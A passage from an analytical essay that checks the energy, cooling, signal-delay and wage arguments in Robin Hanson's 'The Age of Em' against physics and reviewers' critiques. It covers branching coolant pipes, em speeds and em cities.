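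Hanson applies this in the book, where ems who interact agree to reverse their messages within a shared reversing period. Distance limits how short that period can be. He says kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes 0.05 milliseconds to travel that far, so sending a message and reversing it takes at least 0.1 milliseconds, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. If each step of the emulation covers one subjective millisecond, a reversing period of 100 steps would leave no time to use the message. A period of 1,000 steps would leave plenty of time, but with ten segments per level it would require 6.9 runs per step instead of 3.6.

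Unsending messages would hardly be worthwhile for ordinary conversation. If messages carried as much data as the senses do, erasing them would again take only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Unsending would matter more between the processors of a single em, which exchange far more data and can easily follow the same schedule.

### Energy use of the whole em economy

Another reason Hanson expects ems to use little energy is that Earth has much more material for building computers than energy for running them at full speed. *The Age of Em* illustrates this with an estimate from Freitas that densely packed nanotechnology running at maximum output would use about 10 watts per cubic centimetre. A city of such machines 100 metres tall and 10 kilometres on each side would have a volume of 10¹⁶ cubic centimetres and use 10¹⁷ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and absorbs about 1.2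 × 10¹⁷, so Hanson is roughly right that one city could use all the sunlight Earth receives.

The sociologist Steve Fuller objected in a review that computers able to do the brain's work have needed too much energy to be practical in the long term. He warned that an em civilisation could consume more of Earth's energy than the human one before it. Hanson replied on his blog that, by the book's estimate, an em would use much less energy than a brain at the same mental speed. He wrote that energy might eventually limit the em economy, but doubted it would do so within the one or two years that the era lasts.

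Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so at the brain's efficiency it would use 20 kilowatts. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts), enough for a billion such ems. Hanson predicts many billions of ems, and perhaps trillions, in the book's introductory pages. At the brain's efficiency, a trillion such ems would use 1,000 times as much power as humanity does now. To stay within humanity's present use, they would have to be 1,000 times as efficient as brains.

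Electricity can be cheap for each mind even when there isn't enough to run all of them. In the prize discussion, Byrnes remarked that the electricity for an AI server using 1,000 times a brain's power would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. Cannell replied that the world's power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could support only 250 million such servers at 20 kilowatts each.

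Growth makes the problem more urgent. The ceiling of 10¹⁷ watts is 5,000 times humanity's present 20 terawatts, or a little over 12 doublings. If energy use grew in step with an economy that doubled every month, it would pass the ceiling in the thirteenth month. Ems that began with 1% of humanity's present energy use would reach it after about 19 months. A thousandfold improvement in efficiency would delay the date by only ten months. Hanson's doubt is therefore reasonable if the era lasts one year or efficiency improves very quickly, but not if energy use doubles monthly for two years.

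Practical limits would come sooner. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would cover all of Earth's land after about eight doublings. Nuclear power would avoid that limit but add heat that the planet has to radiate into space. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the extra heat would warm Earth by about 0.7 °C after six doublings, 5 °C after nine and 35 °C after twelve, before any climate feedbacks. Solar power adds much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway.

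Scarce energy would slow the em economy but not stop it immediately. If energy and cooling became four times as expensive, the cheapest gate speed, √(p/q), would halve, as would the energy used per operation, while the cost per operation, 2√(pq), would double. An em could still think at its old speed if its operator spread it over twice as many processors. Under a fixed energy supply, four times as many processors, each running at half speed, would do twice as much computing. An economy that doubled its hardware every month could therefore double its computing every two months, until leakage and unavoidable erasures used most of the energy.

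## Cooling, dense cities and the economic predictions

Nearly all the electricity an em city uses turns into heat, which the city must remove. Hardware fills the city's volume, but coolant can enter and leave only through its surface. If a cube-shaped city doubles in width, it holds eight times as much hardware but has only four times as much surface, so twice as much heat has to cross each square metre. Cooling therefore seems to limit how large a dense city can grow.

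### Branching pipes

In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson argues that branching pipes remove this limit. Large mains bring cold fluid into the city and split into ever smaller pipes that reach every part of it, and a matching set carries the hot fluid out. He says the pipes' share of the city's volume then rises only with the logarithm of that volume. Each doubling of the city adds one larger size of pipe, which takes up the same extra share of space as the last.

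Economists often model a city's output as its activity raised to a power slightly above one. A power eventually outgrows a logarithm, so Hanson concludes that the extra output of larger cities easily outweighs the burden of their extra pipes. A share of volume can't exceed 100%, so the logarithmic rule for pipes makes more sense if it describes pipe volume per cubic metre of hardware. If doubling a city's size raises that figure from 1 to 1.05 cubic metres, the larger city has 2.4% less hardware per cubic metre of city. If output rises as activity to the power 1.1, the larger city still produces about 4% more per cubic metre.

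Hanson's post doesn't derive the logarithmic rule, but the rule is easy to check for smooth flow. If a district doubles in width, its main pipe must carry eight times as much heat. If the pipe keeps the same share of the district's volume, it becomes twice as wide and twice as long, and the fluid must move twice as fast. In smooth flow, the pressure lost along a pipe is proportional to speed × length ÷ width², so it stays the same. Each new size of pipe therefore adds the same share of volume and the same pressure loss.

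Hanson says the design also works for turbulent flow, but this looks wrong. In turbulent flow, the pressure loss is roughly proportional to speed² × pipe length ÷ pipe width, so it quadruples each time the district doubles in width. Water in large mains is nearly always turbulent. Whether this matters in practice depends on how fast the water has to move, which depends on how much heat each kilogram can carry.

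A reader on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that cities grow outward more than upward, so their heat should rise with ground area and the room for pipes with perimeter. This hardly changes the problem, because doubling the width of a flat city quadruples its heat but only doubles its perimeter, so twice as much heat still has to cross each metre of perimeter.

The claim that pipes fill about half the city is weaker. Hanson bases it on the rule that an operator spends as much on hardware as on energy and cooling combined, but equal spending does not mean equal volume. If rent were the main cost of both hardware and pipes, each would get space in proportion to its spending, and pipes would fill only a third of the space if energy took half of the energy-and-cooling budget. If instead cooling took that whole budget and hardware cost ten times as much per litre as pipes, including rent,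 pipes would fill 91%. The book's *Introduction* also includes transport pipes in the half, so the figure is at best a rough guess.

### Ice in, near-boiling water out

Hanson suggests that the pipes may carry in a slurry of ice and water and carry out water near boiling point. Melting a kilogram of ice absorbs 334 kilojoules (kJ), and heating the meltwater from 0 to 100 °C absorbs another 418 kJ, for a total of about 750 kJ. A slurry needs some liquid to flow, so it absorbs less heat, about 520 kJ per kilogram if it is 30% ice.

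Present cooling systems carry far less heat per kilogram. In an IBM system described by Scientific American, water enters at 60 °C and leaves at 65 °C, carrying away 21 kJ per kilogram. The system keeps its chips at about 75 °C because components begin to malfunction above 85 °C. Em hardware would have to tolerate higher temperatures, since the last processors the water passes must be at least as hot as the water.

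Because each kilogram of water carries so much heat, the water can move slowly. The city in Hanson's energy estimate is 100 metres tall and 10 kilometres on each side. If inlet pipes covered a quarter of its outer walls, water entering at one metre per second and absorbing 750 kJ per kilogram would remove 750 terawatts, nearly 40 times humanity's present power use. Turbulence would waste little energy at that speed. Only a city running near the estimate's maximum output, 10¹⁷ watts, would be hard to cool this way, because its water would have to enter at over 130 metres per second. Hanson's conclusion that cooling need not limit city size therefore holds over a wide range, even though his logarithmic rule does not.

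Finding enough cold water is harder. Hanson says his argument assumes big reservoirs of cool fluid, such as air or water. A city using 20 terawatts, as much as humanity uses now, would need about 27,000 tonnes of slurry a second, roughly an eighth of the flow of the Amazon. Few rivers could supply that much, though the sea could.

Cold coasts would therefore suit em cities. Water that starts at 0 °C can absorb a third more heat before boiling than water that starts at 25 °C, and a cold climate can supply ice cheaply. In a warm place, the city would have to spend energy making ice to save space on pipes. Making each kilogram takes at least 33 kJ of work if the plant releases its heat at 27 °C, and real machines need several times that. Hanson expects the first cities that support ems to gain an advantage, and cheap cooling could help a cold port become one of them. But the first em cities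 would be small enough to cool almost anywhere, so cheap power or permissive laws might matter more at the start.

### Why running hot helps less than expected

Running hardware hotter could help a city that is short of cooling, because heat flows faster from hardware to coolant when the temperature difference is larger. But Hanson points out, in a passage on *reversible computing*, that hotter reversible hardware also has more heat to remove. Its heat depends on how many bits of entropy it produces, and each bit releases heat in proportion to temperature.

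Suppose the coolant is at 0 °C and the hardware warms from 50 to 100 °C. Conduction then removes twice as much heat, but each operation also releases 15% more heat because the hardware's absolute temperature rises from 323 to 373 kelvin. The hardware can therefore do 73% more computing, while conventional hardware with a fixed loss per operation could do 100% more. Slurry that is nearly all ice carries away 38% more heat if it leaves as water at 100 °C rather than 50 °C, but this allows only 20% more computing, again because each operation releases more heat. Transistors also leak more current when hot, which reduces the benefit further.

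Refrigerating the hardware does not help either. In *the ultimate refrigerator*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1997) argued that erasing bits at low temperatures has no particular advantage. If it did, a machine could erase bits in the cold, reverse the process somewhere warm and gain energy from nothing. The arithmetic supports this. Erasing a bit at 273 K takes 9% less energy than at 300 K, but pumping the heat back up to 300 K uses at least as much energy as this saves. A natural cold reservoir does give the 9% saving, because it stays cold without refrigeration.

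The hardware's real waste is entropy, so engineers can measure cooling in bits. A 1997 slide on revcomp.info's *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* does this for Drexler's "fractal plumbing", an earlier design for branching coolant pipes. At 10 kilowatts per square centimetre and 273 K, the plumbing removes 3.8 × 10²⁴ bits per second through each square centimetre. By the slide's figures, an optical fibre carries almost 400 billion times less entropy through the same area, so a city could not export much of its waste as data. This counts against a suggestion from one of Hanson's blog readers to keep the entropy in digital form so that it would be easier to move.

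### Why ems would crowd together

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few very large, dense cities. According to the chapter *Infrastructure*, high rents would make city centres extend further above and below ground. Centres would use denser hardware even where it costs more per operation, and would place lighter devices higher up to save on supporting structures. City utilities would control dust, humidity and vibration, perhaps under a dome, and the temperatures and chemicals inside could be harmful to humans.

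In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute questioned the evidence for these cities. He noted that Hanson cites a popular article about Amazon's large data centres to support the claim that urban concentration will continue to bring benefits. Baum allowed that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but said this does not follow from the size of the data centres.

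In *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that economists understand in some detail what makes economic activity cluster. He argued that travel congestion, one of the main forces against clustering, would be much weaker for ems, while most of the forces in favour would remain strong. This is a better argument than the one based on data centres, but it does not make data centres good evidence.

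Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, doubted the argument in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*. He observed that telecommuting had done little to make cities larger, and asked why virtual beings would need to live near one another. Signal delay is a good answer. Human telecommuters can talk across an ocean without much trouble, but a kilo-em would experience the same delay as 1,000 times longer, which is why its comfortable meetings have a 15-kilometre limit. Physical travel would be even worse. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calculates in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that a one-hour flight would last about forty subjective days.

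### Typical speed

Signal delay also helps explain why Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed. The first ems would run near human speed, but in the chapter *Variations* he predicts an early move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. An hour of subjective work costs about the same at any of these speeds, so employers can choose a speed for reasons other than cost.

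Slow ems would find the world changing too quickly. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em experiences 83 years per doubling and can finish a long career before its job changes much. An em at 250 times human speed gets only 21 years. Fast ems have the opposite problem, because distance matters more to them:

| Speed, relative to a human | Subjective years per doubling | Comfortable meeting distance |
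|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21 | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 83 | 15 km |
| 4,000 | 333 | 3.75 km |

A speed of about 1,000 times human speed suits both a century-long career and a large city. This figure depends as much on the economy doubling every month as on the speed of light. If the economy doubled once a year, an em running at 83 times human speed would still experience 83 years per doubling and could meet others 180 kilometres away.

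Hanson expects typical speeds to decline slowly as cities spread out and signals take longer to cross them, but the decline might be fast. If a city grew equally in all three dimensions and its volume doubled every month along with the economy, it would be 16 times as wide after a year. Ems who still wanted to meet across the city would have to slow down to about 60 times human speed, unless hardware became much denser.

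### Wages, population and retirement

Hanson predicts that almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once employers can choose among copies of about 1,000 scanned people and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Whenever an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy, and the extra copies push the wage down. In a comment under one review of the book, a commenter, apparently Hanson, guesses that typical pay is 10% above subsistence.

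Physics determines the cost that wages fall towards, while the factor of four is an economic estimate. If higher energy prices doubled the cost of running an em, its wage would also have to rise, but the em would be no richer because it would spend the extra pay on hardware and electricity.

Wages should also fall as computing gets cheaper. The same income then supports more ems, so *Variations* predicts that the em population, weighted by speed, will grow faster than the economy. The square-root rule for reversible hardware determines how much faster. Suppose the price of hardware halves each time the economy doubles, while energy prices and gate efficiency stay the same. The cost of an em then falls by a factor of 1.4 per doubling, so the population grows 2.8-fold. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times larger and the population about 33,000 times larger. If the cost of an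 em fell as fast as the price of hardware, the population would be about a million times larger.

Retirement is cheap because a slow em needs little hardware. Alexander gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At 1% interest, the savings earn 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. This works as long as cost stays proportional to speed.

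The interest rate in the example is probably far too low for an economy that doubles every month. If the $10 also doubled in a month, it would earn more than the $8.33 cost of a month at full speed. An em with any savings might then not need to slow down much.

Slow retirees save money but experience little time before the era ends. In two calendar years, an em running at a thousandth of human speed experiences about 17 hours. Hanson notes that one at a millionth would experience about a minute. A war or collapse that is subjectively centuries away for a fast em could be only hours away for a retiree.

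### What the reviewers disputed

Apart from Fuller's objection about energy, the reviews focused on other parts of the book. None of Caplan's ten criticisms in Econlib (2016) concerns the physics of computing. In the closest one, he argued against monthly doubling of the economy, expecting zoning, natural resources and location to slow growth. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

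In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that people could have raised the same objection before farming and before industry, and that the book describes what happens once society has overcome such obstacles. This is a fair answer about zoning, but past growth is weak evidence against a physical limit such as Earth's supply of sunlight.

Caplan cared more about which people would become ems. He thought owners would copy the most docile workers and treat them as slaves. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes his estimate that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. He tested this on five randomly chosen pages and then lowered the figure to 80%. The pages came only from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, so the test did not cover the physics. Slavery would not remove the physical costs either, because, as Hanson told a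 commenter on Caplan's review, ems cost money whether or not anyone pays them.

Alexander mentioned the cooling pipes as one of Hanson's pet topics but did not dispute them. He argued that AI would probably arrive before ems, which now looks right. He also feared that employers would adjust ems' minds until they could think of nothing but work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims about what would happen if ems came first. He replied to the fear about employers that breaks, wandering thoughts and social ties make people more productive, so employers would have reason to keep them.

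Other reviewers also focused on people and method. In Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a computer scientist doubted that copies of humans would be as rational as Hanson expects, or would want a short life and a long retirement. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey praised the book and described the three technologies that emulation requires.

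Anders Sandberg, who has written on the feasibility of brain emulation, thought Hanson had spent too little effort showing that emulation was plausible. His *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, does not discuss heat, cooling or reversible hardware. But he proposed looking for the smallest change in Hanson's assumptions that would radically change the outcome, a test that would suit these topics.
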